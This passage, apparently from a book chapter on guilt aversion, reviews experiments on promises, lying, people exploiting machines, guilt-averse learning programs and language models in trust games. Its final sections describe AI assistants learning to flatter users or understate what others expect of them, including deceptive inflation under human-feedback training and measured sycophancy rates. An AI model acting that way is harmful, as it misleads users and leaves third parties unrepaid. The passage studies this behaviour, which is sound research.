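| 5 | Truster | 46 | 67% | 39% | 26% |
| 7 | Nobody | 48 | 23% | 25% | 8% |
| 7 | Trustee | 49 | 47% | 49% | 31% |

Notes from trustees increased both trusting and sharing by a statistically significant amount at both stakes. Notes from trusters had no significant effect.

Charness and Dufwenberg sorted the notes by whether they contained a promise or statement of intent. Other notes mentioned laundry or wished the truster luck. Of the 48 trustees who promised to share, 79 per cent did, compared with 33 per cent of the 43 who wrote something else or nothing. In the sessions without notes, 34 per cent of trustees shared, so being able to write made no difference to those who didn't promise. Trustees who meant to share anyway may have been more likely to promise, but that can't explain why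 sharing rose overall. Some trustees lied. One wrote "You have my word" and then didn't share, and another drew a table of the payoffs, promised not to take the 14, and took it.

Beliefs moved in the direction guilt aversion requires. When keeping paid 5, the average truster's estimate of sharing rose from 41 to 59 per cent once trustees could write messages, and the average trustee's guess about that estimate rose from 46 to 64 per cent. In every version, trustees who shared gave higher guesses of what trusters had expected than trustees who grabbed did, though false consensus could also produce that pattern.

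Trustees who promised differed much less from those who didn't in their beliefs than in their behaviour. Those who promised guessed 63 per cent on average, and those who didn't guessed 55. If guilt were the only motive, a rise from 55 to 63 per cent would change the choice only of trustees whose θ lay between about 0.63 and 0.73, yet the rates of sharing differed by 46 percentage points. The measurement may explain part of this gap, because the question was about trusters in general, and a trustee who thought his note had particularly impressed his own truster could not report it.

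Charness and Dufwenberg argued against the explanation that people simply dislike lying. If it were correct, trustees who wrote notes should share more often than trustees who received them, even when their second-order beliefs are the same. A regression showed no significant difference, but it covered only 88 trustees, and the averages suggest that giving one's word did have an effect. Trustees who wrote notes had an average second-order belief of 64 per cent, and 67 per cent of them shared. Among trustees who received notes, the average belief was not much lower, at 58 per cent, but only 39 per cent shared.

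Being observed by the experimenters does not seem to explain why trustees kept their promises. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* describes a repetition of the experiment under a double-blind procedure, which prevents the experimenters from linking choices to people. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones.

### Keeping a promise to somebody else's partner

If a promise both raises expectations and creates an obligation, comparing people who promised with people who didn't can't show which of the two matters. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated the two effects by switching partners after the promise.

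He had 192 students in Jena, Germany, play eight rounds, never meeting the same person twice. In each round, two students exchanged short messages, and chance then made one of them the dictator. The dictator had the same choice as the trustees in Santa Barbara, with euros instead of dollars. Nobody knew while chatting who would be the dictator, so most students promised to share if chosen. Before the dictators decided, the computer gave half of them a new recipient from another pair. The dictator knew about the switch and could read his new recipient's earlier chat. The recipient knew only that there was a 50 per cent chance of a switch.

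A recipient who had received a promise therefore had the same expectations whether or not her dictator was the one who had made it. If dictators care only about her expectations, they should be as likely to share after another dictator's promise as after their own. The table gives the percentage of dictators who shared, with their average second-order belief (from 0 to 1) in brackets.

| | Same partner | New partner, who had received a promise | New partner, who had not |
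|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator had promised | 73% (0.80) | 54% (0.76) | 52% (0.62) |
| Dictator had not promised | 52% (0.60) | 54% (0.70) | 56% (0.58) |

Dictators kept 73 per cent of their own promises but honoured only 54 per cent of the promises that somebody else had made, although they thought the recipients expected almost the same in both cases. They kept their own promises more often in all six sessions. The gap doesn't seem to come from having chatted with the recipient, since dictators who hadn't promised were no more generous to their chat partner than to a stranger. Vanberg concluded that people prefer to keep their word for its own sake.

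He also concluded that changes in expectations can't account for the effect of promises. The evidence that expectations have no effect at all is weaker. Dictators with new partners had higher second-order beliefs if the partner had received a promise (0.76 against 0.62 among dictators who had made a promise themselves), but they shared no more often. Under simple guilt, though, that difference in beliefs would change the choices only of dictators with a θ between about 0.53 and 0.65. Few people may fall into that range, and a comparison between 238 choices and 56 could easily miss them.

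Vanberg allows that people may well feel guilty about breaking a promise, but he disputes what triggers the guilt. In the 2007 theory, it comes from a gap between what the other person expected and what happened, whereas in his account it comes from failing to meet an obligation. This distinction resembles Bicchieri's between empirical and normative expectations, except that here the obligation comes from the dictator's own promise and is owed to a particular person.

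### Changing the expectation but not the promise

Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and expectations*, took the opposite approach. They kept each promiser paired with the person who had received the promise and varied how much that person could expect.

Students at the University of California, Los Angeles, played a game in which the dictator first sent the recipient a message. The recipient could then end the game, with $2 for each player, or stay. If she stayed, the computer picked one of two random devices. The dictator had a 5/6 chance of being able to give her money with the reliable device and a 1/6 chance with the unreliable one. Both players knew which device was in use, but only the dictator then learned whether he could give. If he could, he chose how much to give, up to $12, and each $3 she received cost him $1.

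A recipient who is sure that the dictator will give her all he can expects $10 with the reliable device and $2 with the unreliable one. If the dictator turns out to be able to give, the same promise binds him in both cases, but he lets her down by much less if he breaks it after she has learned that the device is unreliable.

Dictators who had promised gave $7.08 on average with the reliable device and $6.48 with the unreliable one. The difference is small but highly significant. Dictators who hadn't promised also gave slightly more with the reliable device, but not significantly. Each dictator chose for both devices, so some may have felt they should give different answers. Ederer and Stremitzer reply that a later study, in which each person faced only one device, had similar results. With either device, recipients found out at the end whether the dictator had been able to give, so he couldn't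 pass off a broken promise as bad luck.

Simple guilt can't explain most of the money given. Giving a recipient $1 costs the dictator about 33 cents, so simple guilt makes anyone with θ above 1/3 give exactly what he thinks she expects. If she expects him to keep his promise, that is about $10 with one device and about $2 with the other, but dictators who had promised cut their giving by only 60 cents. Either most of them had another reason to give, such as the promise itself, or they considered what she expected *from a dictator who was able to give*, which is the same for both devices.

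Ederer and Stremitzer reconcile their result with Vanberg's through a theory they call conditional guilt aversion, in which people care about disappointing somebody's expectations only if their own promise supports those expectations. A dictator who inherits another person's promise can therefore ignore it. They point out that the common law is similar, since someone who loses money by relying on an expectation has a claim on that basis only if the other party's promise led them to rely on it. But they didn't assign promises at random, and the people who promise may also be the ones who mind disappointing others.

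### Varying both at once

Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Promises, Expectations & Causation*, combined the two approaches. They repeated Vanberg's experiment with 192 students in Rome, but told participants after the chat that the chance of a switch was either 25 or 75 per cent. A recipient who has received a promise should be less hopeful when a switch is likely, because she will probably face a dictator who didn't make it. Recipients were less hopeful, and dictators realised it. The table covers dictators who had made a promise.

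| Chance of a switch | Dictator's second-order belief | Shared with same partner | Shared with new partner who had received a promise | Shared with new partner who had not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.80 | 51% | 47% | 24% |
| 75% | 0.66 | 58% | 28% | 27% |

Dictators whose partner was not switched did not keep their promises more often when the partner expected more, which contradicts the expectation-based explanation. They kept them less often (51 against 58 per cent), though the difference isn't significant. The evidence that dictators care about keeping their own word was mixed. When switches were likely, they kept their own promise about twice as often as somebody else's (58 against 28 per cent), but when switches were unlikely, the two rates were nearly equal (51 and 47 per cent).

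Dictators with a new partner did respond to expectations. They honoured another person's promise 47 per cent of the time when the recipient was hopeful and 28 per cent when she was less hopeful. This is the reverse of what conditional guilt aversion predicts, since under that theory other people's promises shouldn't matter. But the 47 per cent comes from only 47 choices, and the 24 per cent beside it from 21. Di Bartolomeo and colleagues also found no such response among dictators who hadn't promised anything themselves.

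The failure to find an effect of expectations on people's own promises is weaker evidence against guilt aversion than it seems. A change in beliefs from 0.80 to about 0.65 would affect only dictators with a θ between 0.5 and about 0.62. There were 214 such choices at the higher expectation and 72 at the lower, so even if we treat each choice as independent, the true effect of the higher expectation could be anywhere from about 20 points less sharing to 6 points more. Ederer and Stremitzer's dictators gave about 5 per cent more of the maximum when expectations were high, which is within that range.

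Taken together, the experiments support the commitment explanation more than the expectations explanation. In Jena, and in Rome when switches were common, people treated their own promises differently from other people's when expectations were the same. The size of the difference varies a good deal, and some of it may be loyalty to someone they had talked to. In Rome, dictators who hadn't made a promise shared 27 per cent of the time with their chat partner and 15 per cent with a stranger who hadn't received a promise either. Expectations probably matter too, but the clearest evidence of their effect on people's own promises is a difference of 60 cents. Charness and Dufwenberg's data had originally suggested that expectations are the main reason people keep promises, but none of these experiments showed that.

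The two explanations also differ on what would weaken a promise. If the truster says she doesn't believe the promise, a trustee who cares only about her expectations can grab without guilt, but one who cares about keeping his word can't, unless he thinks her disbelief releases him.

### Asking, and making people feel guilty

A player who knows that the other is guilt-averse has a reason to manipulate his beliefs. Suppose again that the trustee has a θ of 0.6, so he shares if he thinks the truster put the chance of sharing above two thirds. If he thinks she put it at 50 per cent, he will grab. She would therefore like to tell him that she expects him to share, whether or not she does.

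Every truster would like to tell the trustee that she is confident, and a pessimistic truster gains as much from saying so as a confident one does. A trustee who thinks about this should ignore the claim. Handing over the money is more convincing, because it costs her a sure 5.

A request such as "please share" is weaker evidence of the truster's expectations than a claim to be confident, because she can wish for something without expecting it. Under simple guilt, a request works only if the trustee takes it as a sign that she expects to get what she asked for. Under the commitment explanation, a request should have no direct effect, because the trustee hasn't given his word.

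When trusters in Santa Barbara could write notes, trustees' second-order beliefs were higher than in the sessions without notes (an average of 58 against 46 per cent), but trustees shared slightly less often (39 against 44 per cent). Trusters were a little more inclined to trust, perhaps because they thought asking would help. With only about 45 pairs in each version, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from asking. It also tested only anonymous notes, which are much easier to ignore than a request made in person.

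Charness and Dufwenberg nevertheless suspected that people exploit guilt outside the laboratory. They suggested, not entirely seriously, that researchers write papers in a tone that implies they expect a good journal to accept them, so that a wavering referee will feel bad about refusing. They also described a San Francisco restaurant that gave guests a card in six languages explaining that good service in the United States earns a tip of at least 15 per cent. For a foreign guest with a θ above 1 in the tipping example, the card changes τ, the tip the waiter expects, and so changes what the guest pays. The card would have the same effect on a guest who only wanted to follow the local custom.

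Reminding someone of a promise should work better than asking for a favour, whether people keep promises because others expect them to or because they feel obliged to, since a reminder brings both the expectation and the obligation to mind. Ederer and Stremitzer advise people who have received a promise to remind the person who made it, particularly when they have no other way to enforce it.

### Lying to someone who doesn't know the stakes

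Breaking a promise disappoints the expectations it raised, but a lie can disappoint someone without having raised her expectations. In an experiment that Gneezy published in 2005, a sender knew what options A and B would pay each player, and the receiver did not. The sender told her that one option would earn her more money, and she then chose one. Option A always paid her more than option B, and option B always paid him more than option A, so he lied if he told her that B would earn her more.

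Gneezy compared three sets of payoffs. The table lists the sender's payoff first. The last two columns assume that the receiver expected $10 and that the sender is sure she will follow his advice.

| | Option A | Option B | Sender gains by lying | Lie adds to her disappointment | Sender lies if θ is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gain, small loss | 5, 6 | 6, 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Small gain, large loss | 5, 15 | 6, 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |
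| Large gain, large loss | 5, 15 | 15, 5 | 10 | 5 | 2 |

In 2013, Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg used guilt to explain the results. In Battigalli's account, the receiver can't tell which set of payoffs she is facing, so she expects the same amount in all three cases, whichever option the sender recommends. A guilt-averse sender should then lie least often when lying would gain him 1 and cost her 10, and most often when it would gain him 10 and cost her 10. The frequency of lies in Gneezy's data followed this order.

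The last part of the prediction holds because disappointment doesn't grow in proportion to losses. Getting 5 instead of 15 costs the receiver 10, but if she expected 10, the lie disappoints her by only 5. An altruistic sender, by contrast, cares about the full 10. If he values her money at a fraction a of his own, he lies whenever a is below 1, whether both stakes are small or both are large. So altruism alone predicts equally frequent lies in those two cases. A fixed dislike of lying predicts equally frequent lies in the two cases where the sender gains only 1.

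Altruism combined with a fixed dislike of lying also predicts this order, so the order alone doesn't show that senders are avoiding guilt. Khalmetski's 2016 experiment is better evidence, because senders with the same gain lied less when receivers had more reason to be hopeful, which neither altruism nor a fixed dislike of lying predicts.

The argument also assumes that the sender thinks the receiver will probably follow his advice. If he expected her to do the opposite, he could deceive her by telling the truth. And if nobody expects honesty, a lie disappoints no one, so there is no reason to feel guilty about it. Charness and Dufwenberg give the example of poker, where players mislead each other without feeling bad about it, whereas someone with a fixed dislike of lying should dislike the game.

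### Advice that lowers expectations, and saying nothing

Gneezy's sender could only recommend an option. An adviser who can also say how good an option is can avoid guilt in another way, by lowering the other person's expectations.

Suppose an adviser can sell a client one of two products. The better one is worth 10 to her and the worse one 6, but he earns an extra commission of 4 on the worse one. If she expects 10, selling her the worse product lets her down by 4, so he sells her the better one if his guilt sensitivity θ is above 1. Now suppose he can tell her that 6 is the most anyone can hope for. If she believes him, he can sell her the worse product without disappointing her, so he feels no guilt and keeps the commission, however large his θ is. This lie helps a guilt-averse adviser, but one who cared only about money would not need it, since he could sell her the worse product whatever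 she expected.

Shading advice this way works only up to a point. A client who knows that advisers play things down will expect more than they tell her, and if an adviser is too gloomy, she may not buy anything. The lie also reduces only his simple guilt. If he also dislikes lying for its own sake, as some people in Abeler and colleagues' experiments seem to, he will feel bad about the lie instead.

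A trustee can avoid that problem by staying silent. Suppose the trustee in the mini-game has a θ of 0.6 and a third option, which gives the truster 16 and leaves him with 8. If she knows about the option and counts on it, sharing equally would let her down by 6 and be worth only 6.4 to him, and grabbing would be worth 4.4, so he gives her the 16 and ends up with 8. If she has never heard of the option, she can expect at most 10, so he shares equally and keeps 10 without letting her down. He therefore gains 2 by not mentioning the option.

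He is better off saying nothing than announcing that he won't use the option. She learns from the announcement that the option exists and may start to hope for it anyway. A trustee who cared only about the division of money would choose the same way whether or not she knew about the option. An altruist, for example, would choose the generous option if he valued her money at more than three eighths of his own, even if she didn't know about it.

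## When one of the players is a machine

Promises and requests work through guilt only if there is somebody to let down. When a computer program plays the truster in the trust mini-game, there may be nobody. The program has no use for money, and although it may contain a forecast of how often trustees share, the trustee may not see that forecast as a hope. The prediction of simple guilt therefore depends on who receives the truster's money and what that person expected.

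| Who receives the truster's money | Altruistic or inequity-averse trustee | Guilt-averse trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Grabs | Grabs |
| An owner who doesn't know about the game | Shares if he cares enough about the owner's money | Grabs |
| An owner who expects sharing with probability α | Shares if he cares enough about the owner's money | Shares if θ is above 0.4/α |

Reciprocity requires someone who meant to be kind. The owner of a program might count if they told it to trust strangers. If the program trusts because of a random draw, the trustee has nobody to repay.

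### People exploit cooperative programs

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) used a game very close to the mini-game. The first player could stop, which gave each player 30 points, or trust the second player, who could share (70 each) or take 100 and leave the first player nothing. The 403 participants knew whether they were playing with a person or an AI system. The instructions said the AI had been developed to reason much as people do. The AI's choices copied how often people had made each choice in the same role.

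Second players shared with a person 75 per cent of the time and with the AI system 34 per cent of the time. Before that, 83 per cent had predicted that the AI system would trust them, compared with 79 per cent for a person, so they were not more suspicious of it.

The researchers asked second players what the first player would do, but not what the first player expected of them. A first player who cares about points trusts only if she thinks the second player is more than 43 per cent likely to share. A second player who thought the AI system reasoned this way should have concluded that it was counting on him to share. Either most participants didn't think it had expectations, or they didn't mind disappointing it, and we can't tell which from the experiment.

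A wish to beat the machine doesn't seem to be the reason. In another of the games, a player who expects cooperation can earn more than his partner only by accepting less money than he would get by cooperating. People cooperated in that game about as often with the AI system (80 per cent) as with a person (86 per cent).

Isoni and Sugden's paradox raises a different doubt, because a first player who trusts in order to get 70 may not have done anyone a favour. Karpus and colleagues therefore designed a game in which one player takes a risk for the other with nothing to gain. The other player can then split four stars equally or keep them all. People split them with 43 per cent of kind human partners and 22 per cent of kind AI partners. Those who kept everything reported feeling less guilty if the partner was an AI system, which agrees with the title of de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2016), *People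 Do Not Feel Guilty About Exploiting Machines*.

Such ratings leave out the people who shared out of guilt, but here that bias strengthens the result. Some people who exploited the AI system wouldn't have exploited a person, so the group that rated its guilt towards the machine probably included more guilt-prone people, yet it reported less guilt.

### Does a person stand to lose?

In these experiments, nobody received the AI system's points, and the instructions didn't suggest that anybody would. In four follow-up experiments, Karpus and colleagues told half of the participants that the AI system earned money for the institution it represented. People still exploited it in the trust game. But it's hard to say who in an institution would be harmed, or what they expected.

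Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis ran a dictator game in which people decided how much money to send to a machine, and varied what they were told about who would receive its earnings. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary, *Social Preferences Towards Machines and Humans*, people were almost twice as willing to share when another person would receive the earnings as when the instructions didn't mention them. Those who weren't told formed beliefs that favoured themselves, tending to assume that nobody behind the machine stood to lose.

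The published version, *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, had 1,198 participants and reviewed the instructions of more than 160 studies of cooperation with machines. The studies differed greatly in what happened to the machine's payoff and in what participants knew about it. When the instructions don't explain what happens to the payoff, a low rate of sharing may show only that participants believed what was convenient for them.

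Altruism and inequity aversion also predict the effect of a human beneficiary, so the effect doesn't show that guilt causes it. To separate guilt from these motives, an experimenter could compare an owner who is waiting for the money with one who will hear about the game only after being paid. Guilt gives people a reason to share with the first owner but not with the second.

The Japanese results are harder to explain. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated the trust game with 397 people in Japan, and again nobody received the AI system's points. Second players shared with the AI system 56 per cent of the time and with a person 66 per cent of the time. Japanese participants who had exploited the AI system in this game or a prisoner's dilemma rated their guilt at 2.5 on average on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with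 0.7 among Americans.

The paper's claim that exploitation of machines is absent in Japan is too strong. Across the two games, people who knew or expected that their partner would cooperate cooperated 8 percentage points less often with the AI system than with a person, and the study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting a gap of that size. There is much better evidence that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States.

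According to the table above, the Japanese participants had no reason to share with the AI system. Karpus and colleagues suggest that they may have been more likely to imagine a person who would benefit. They may also have thought that a machine can itself be wronged. If they imagined a person, the theory needs no change, and the experimenters didn't control what participants believed. If they thought the machine could be wronged, the theory needs a broader definition of a player.

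Machines also remove the social pressure that makes some people work harder. In *Rac(g)e Against the Machine?*, Corgnet, Hernán-González and Mateo found that people who worked with robots performed worse than those who worked with other people under the same monetary incentives. The gap was largest under team pay, where a slacker costs his teammates money. They attribute the gap to a lack of altruism towards robots and of pressure from them. The effect of material incentives should depend less on who the partner is, since a fine costs the same whoever imposes it. Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) indeed report that rewards and punishments help people overcome their bias against partners they assume to be machines.

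### Letting a machine act for you

People can also interact through a machine, and this doesn't always make them more selfish. In *Social Decisions and Fairness Change When People's Interests Are Represented*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018) report four studies in which participants made fairer decisions in ultimatum and negotiation tasks when they programmed an agent to act for them. The researchers suggest that programming leads people to take a broader perspective.

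In the anger model, a responder who sets a rule before any offer arrives isn't frustrated yet, so she should tell her agent to accept greedy offers that she might reject in person.

Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, studied what 2,658 people considered appropriate when a language model makes decisions for somebody in an economic game. Participants judged offers from machines less appropriate than offers from people, and they thought rejecting a machine's offer was more appropriate. These judgments are normative expectations in Bicchieri's sense, so they don't show what people would do. But someone who delegates an offer to a language model may face more rejections than if they made the same offer themselves.

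Delegation might also make lying easier. *Bad Machines Corrupt Good Morals* reviews the behavioural evidence on whether AI agents corrupt people, and Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg's model of die-roll reports suggests one way it could happen. When θ is 3, the audience suspects a person who claims a five of exaggerating by 1.67 on average, and his dislike of this suspicion cancels out the 5 he earns. Suppose software files the report for him, and the audience blames the software for half of any exaggeration. His dislike of the suspicion then offsets only 2.5, so he gains by claiming a five. As more people do the same, suspicion grows, but only half of it falls on them, as if their θ were 1.5. The model rules out everybody claiming a five only when θ is above 2, so people who care a lot about seeming honest could all end up lying as much as possible. The effect would disappear if the audience blamed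 the owner for whatever the software does.

### Programs with guilt in their reward

Researchers can also put guilt into a program. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and learns to choose actions that bring higher rewards. Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020) subtracted simple guilt from the reward in *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*.

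Their programs played the stag hunt. In one version, the players get 40 each if both hunt the stag and 20 each if both hunt hares. If only one hunts hares, he gets 30 and the other gets nothing. Either choice is an equilibrium if both players make it, but hunting hares is safer, so ordinary learning programs often settle on it.

After each round, the program does three things.

1. It updates two probabilities, a first-order belief that the partner will hunt the stag and a second-order belief about how likely the partner thinks the program is to do so. For the first, it works out what a selfish partner would do, and gives this prediction more weight if earlier ones were right. It moves the second towards what it has just done itself.
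2. It uses both probabilities to calculate the payoff that the partner expected.
3. It subtracts θ times the partner's shortfall from its own reward.

If both probabilities are one half, the partner expects 22.5, the average of the four possible payoffs. If both then hunt hares, the partner gets 20, which is 2.5 less than expected, so the program's payoff is 20 − 2.5θ. If the program hunted the stag alone, it would earn nothing, but the partner would get 30 and not be disappointed. So if θ is above 8, the program prefers the stag whatever the partner does, and the bad equilibrium disappears.

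But if both probabilities are 0.3, the partner expects only 19.7, so getting 20 doesn't disappoint him. With expectations this low, neither player feels guilt, and the bad equilibrium survives however large θ is.

The programs in this experiment had a θ of 200, whereas the average trustee in Lyon would pay 0.31 units to avoid disappointing somebody by one unit. Programs that updated their second-order beliefs learned to cooperate more often than guilt-averse programs that didn't, especially when both players started out unlikely to cooperate. In a version played on a small grid, purely selfish programs never learned to hunt the stag together. Guilt-averse programs learned faster than inequity-averse ones if they started near the hares, but the two did about equally well if they started near the stag.

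Nguyen and colleagues made the problem easier by giving each program its partner's payoffs and telling it whether the partner had followed a cooperative policy. The stag hunt is also a weak test of guilt, because a player who expects his partner to hunt the stag earns more by joining in (40 instead of 30), whereas the trustee in the mini-game gives up 4 by sharing. The study therefore shows that guilt can help programs coordinate, but not that it would stop them from grabbing.

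More recent work by Theodor Cimpeanu and colleagues, which Science News describes in *Can AI 'feel' guilt?*, instead treats guilt as a drive to punish oneself after harming someone, perhaps to signal that one won't do it again. They had programs play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours to see whether those without guilt would outcompete those with it. This kind of guilt is closer to the urge to make amends than to simple guilt, since it is a reaction to harm rather than to a disappointed expectation.

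### Language models in trust games

With a program like Nguyen's, we know the motive depends on beliefs because somebody wrote that dependence into the formula. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, has no such formula to look up, so researchers have to infer its motives from what it does in games described in words.

In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025), Ou, Eikmans and colleagues had ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard play trust games against themselves between November 2023 and January 2024. The models returned money even when the instructions didn't give them a character. Telling them to play as a selfish or an unselfish person changed their choices more than switching between models or games did. Their reactions to the other player's moves appeared random rather than stable.

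Instructions also affect trust, and one line about the objective can eliminate it. Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan (2025), in *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT*, had models send money for ten rounds to a program that returned a fixed share of it. When told to maximise profit with a receiver that returned everything, OpenAI's o1-mini earned only 33 per cent of the possible maximum, which is what a sender earns by never sending anything, and o3-mini earned 40 per cent. DeepSeek-R1, which experimented with small amounts first, earned 75 per cent. These models are now old, and the result is weak evidence about current ones.

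Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, asked 20 newer models what share of the money a trustee would return. Each model saw five earlier transactions and made a prediction, which the researchers used to generate the next five. They repeated this for 30 rounds, until the answers reflected the model's own assumptions rather than the starting data. People in trust experiments return 37 per cent on average. GPT-4.1 came closest to the human pattern, while GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast predicted lower returns.

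They also had GPT-4.1 play the trustee, and its assumptions about other trustees helped to predict what it returned. The same pattern in people makes false consensus hard to rule out. A model that simply does what it thinks trustees usually do would produce this pattern without considering the truster's expectations.

Returning money in a text game therefore doesn't show that a model has a belief-dependent motive. The model may be following a general instruction to be helpful, favouring equal splits, or imitating typical players, including those in published trust experiments. Any of these would lead it to return money whatever the truster expected.

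A better test would change only what the model is told the truster expects. In the mini-game, the experimenter would tell the model in one group of conversations that the truster put the chance of sharing at 20 per cent, and in another that the truster put it at 80 per cent, keeping every other word the same. Simple guilt predicts more sharing in the second group, reciprocity predicts less, and inequity aversion predicts no difference. Ou and colleagues varied the model's character and the type of game, Yan and colleagues varied the players' character, and Li and colleagues varied the objective and the receiver, so none of them ran this test.

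Like a person who is shown a guess, the model might copy the number or treat it as a clue to what trustees normally do. To check for copying, researchers could present the same percentage as something irrelevant, such as the chance of rain. To check for norm-following, they could also state how many trustees share, and vary that number independently of the expectation. They should use a new conversation for each expectation to avoid the problem with menus.

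Even a clear response wouldn't give us a θ comparable to a person's, because a language model in a text game has no money of its own to give up.

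## When an AI system tells people what others expect of them

An AI system can also affect what a guilt-averse person does without being a player, by telling him what someone else expects. People already ask chatbots whether a friend will mind if they cancel dinner, or whether a sister is still waiting for an apology. The answer can change a person's second-order belief, which under simple guilt affects both what he does and how he feels afterwards.

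An invented example based on the trust mini-game shows the harm a wrong answer can do. The truster has already trusted the trustee, whose guilt sensitivity θ is 0.6. Sharing is worth 10 to him, and grabbing is worth 14 minus 0.6 for each unit he thinks she expects to receive, so he shares if he thinks she expects more than 6.67. He asks an AI assistant what she expects and believes the answer.

| She really expects | He is told | He | She gets | His utility as he feels it | His utility at her real expectation |
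|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 5.5 | grabs | 0 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| 5.5 | 9 | shares | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 9 | 9 | shares | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 9 | 5 | grabs | 0 | 11 | 8.6 |

If the assistant overstates her expectation, he shares and gets 10, although grabbing was worth 10.7 by his own preferences. The truster gains 10 from the mistake, so anyone who cared only about the total amount of money would welcome it. If the assistant understates her expectation, he grabs because that seems worth 11 to him, and she gets nothing. But she actually expected 9, and at that expectation grabbing was worth 8.6 to him and sharing was worth 10.

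Suppose the developer trains the assistant to maximise how good users feel afterwards. An accurate answer gives the trustee a payoff of 10 when she expects 9, and 10.7 when she expects 5.5. Telling him she expects 5 gives him 11 in both cases, so training favours understating her expectation, whatever it is. A lower number would make him feel even better, but if he thinks she cares only about money, he won't believe she gave up a sure 5 while expecting less.

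Training an AI system on users' feelings never favours overstating what others expect of them, because overstating can only make users feel worse about taking more for themselves. We should expect overstatement from software that works for somebody else, such as the truster or a charity.

### Utility as felt and utility at the real expectation

The trustee makes the same choices whether we write his guilt in terms of what the truster expected or what he thinks she expected, but the difference matters when we judge the assistant. By understating her expectation, the assistant raised the utility he feels by 1, but lowered his utility by 1.4 if we calculate his guilt from what she actually expected.

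Which measure is right depends on what he cares about. If he minds letting her down, doing so makes him worse off even if he never finds out. If he minds only feeling guilty, a false belief that he hasn't let her down is as good for him as a true one. One way to tell is to ask whether he would want the assistant to correct its mistake after the money had changed hands. The correction would lower his felt utility from 11 to 8.6, and its only use would be to let him make it up to her.

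Some people would probably rather not know what others expect of them. In the 20-country experiment described earlier, givers were less generous when they could avoid learning the consequences of their decisions. But a person who avoids information chooses to do so, whereas the trustee asked a question and got a false answer.

The comforting answer also stops working once users know about it. Suppose the trustee thinks the truster is equally likely to expect 5.5 or 9. Without information, he acts on the average of 7.25 and shares, which is worth 10 to him. With an accurate assistant, he grabs from the first kind of truster and shares with the second, which is worth 10.35 on average. If he knows that an assistant always reports 5, he ignores it and gets 10 again. Accurate reports are therefore worth 0.35 to a user who knows they are accurate. They leave the truster worse off, because they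 reduce the chance that the trustee shares from 100 to 50 per cent.

Researchers had already described a similar problem in training AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a system's behaviour and the system learns to do what earns high ratings. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) shows that if raters see only part of what happened, and the training method assumes they see everything, the system can learn to make results look better than they are. The paper calls this deceptive inflation and recommends making sure that raters can see everything. It is hard to give the trustee the same full view, because the fact he can't see is in another person's mind.

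### Flattering advice and the willingness to make amends

There is good evidence that people prefer advice that excuses their behaviour. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people recall a real conflict and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers told the chatbot to treat the person's actions either as justified or as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People whose chatbot treated their actions as justified were about 10 per cent less willing than the other group to repair the relationship, for example by apologising, and about 25 per cent more convinced that they were right.

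The published version, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), adds another experiment, for a total of 2,405 participants. In the two experiments with imagined conflicts, flattery reduced participants' willingness to make amends by 28 and 21 per cent. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict, and 50 per cent of those who had read flattering advice apologised or admitted fault, against 75 per cent of the others. Participants rated flattering replies as better, and in the two experiments that compared chatbots directly they were 13 per cent more likely to say they would use the flattering one again. Those told that the advice came from an AI system thought less of it, but it did not influence them less.

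A developer who trains on ratings therefore has an incentive to make the system flatter users, as in the example. The experiments don't show that flattery works by lowering second-order beliefs, because the main measures don't include what participants thought the other person expected. Flattery may instead have persuaded them that they had done nothing wrong. But flattering replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, and leaving someone's expectations out of a conversation could have much the same effect as understating them.

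The size of the effect is also uncertain. The experiments compared approval with condemnation, so some of the gap may come from condemnation making people more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. They mostly measured what people intended to do, and only in the United States.

To find out how common flattery is, researchers gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all the writers of these posts to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases. The researchers tested the models between March and August 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

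Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has since measured flattery in real conversations in which people asked for personal guidance. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes, the company reports flattery in 9 per cent of these conversations and 25 per cent of those about relationships. According to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page, the rate was 18 per cent when users objected to something Claude had said and 9 per cent when they didn't. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to judge its own product, and its measure differs from the one Cheng and colleagues used, so we can't tell from these numbers whether flattery has become less common.

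Anthropic's explanation is that Claude is trained to be empathetic and hears only one side of the story. Hearing only one side matters particularly for expectations, because an assistant that talks only to the trustee learns about the truster from someone who would like the truster to have expected little.

Users' ratings may not reveal the problem either. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* covers a separate Anthropic analysis of 1.5 million conversations. It reports that Claude occasionally undermined people's ability to make their own decisions, and that those people at first rated the conversations positively.

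### Raising expectations on somebody else's behalf

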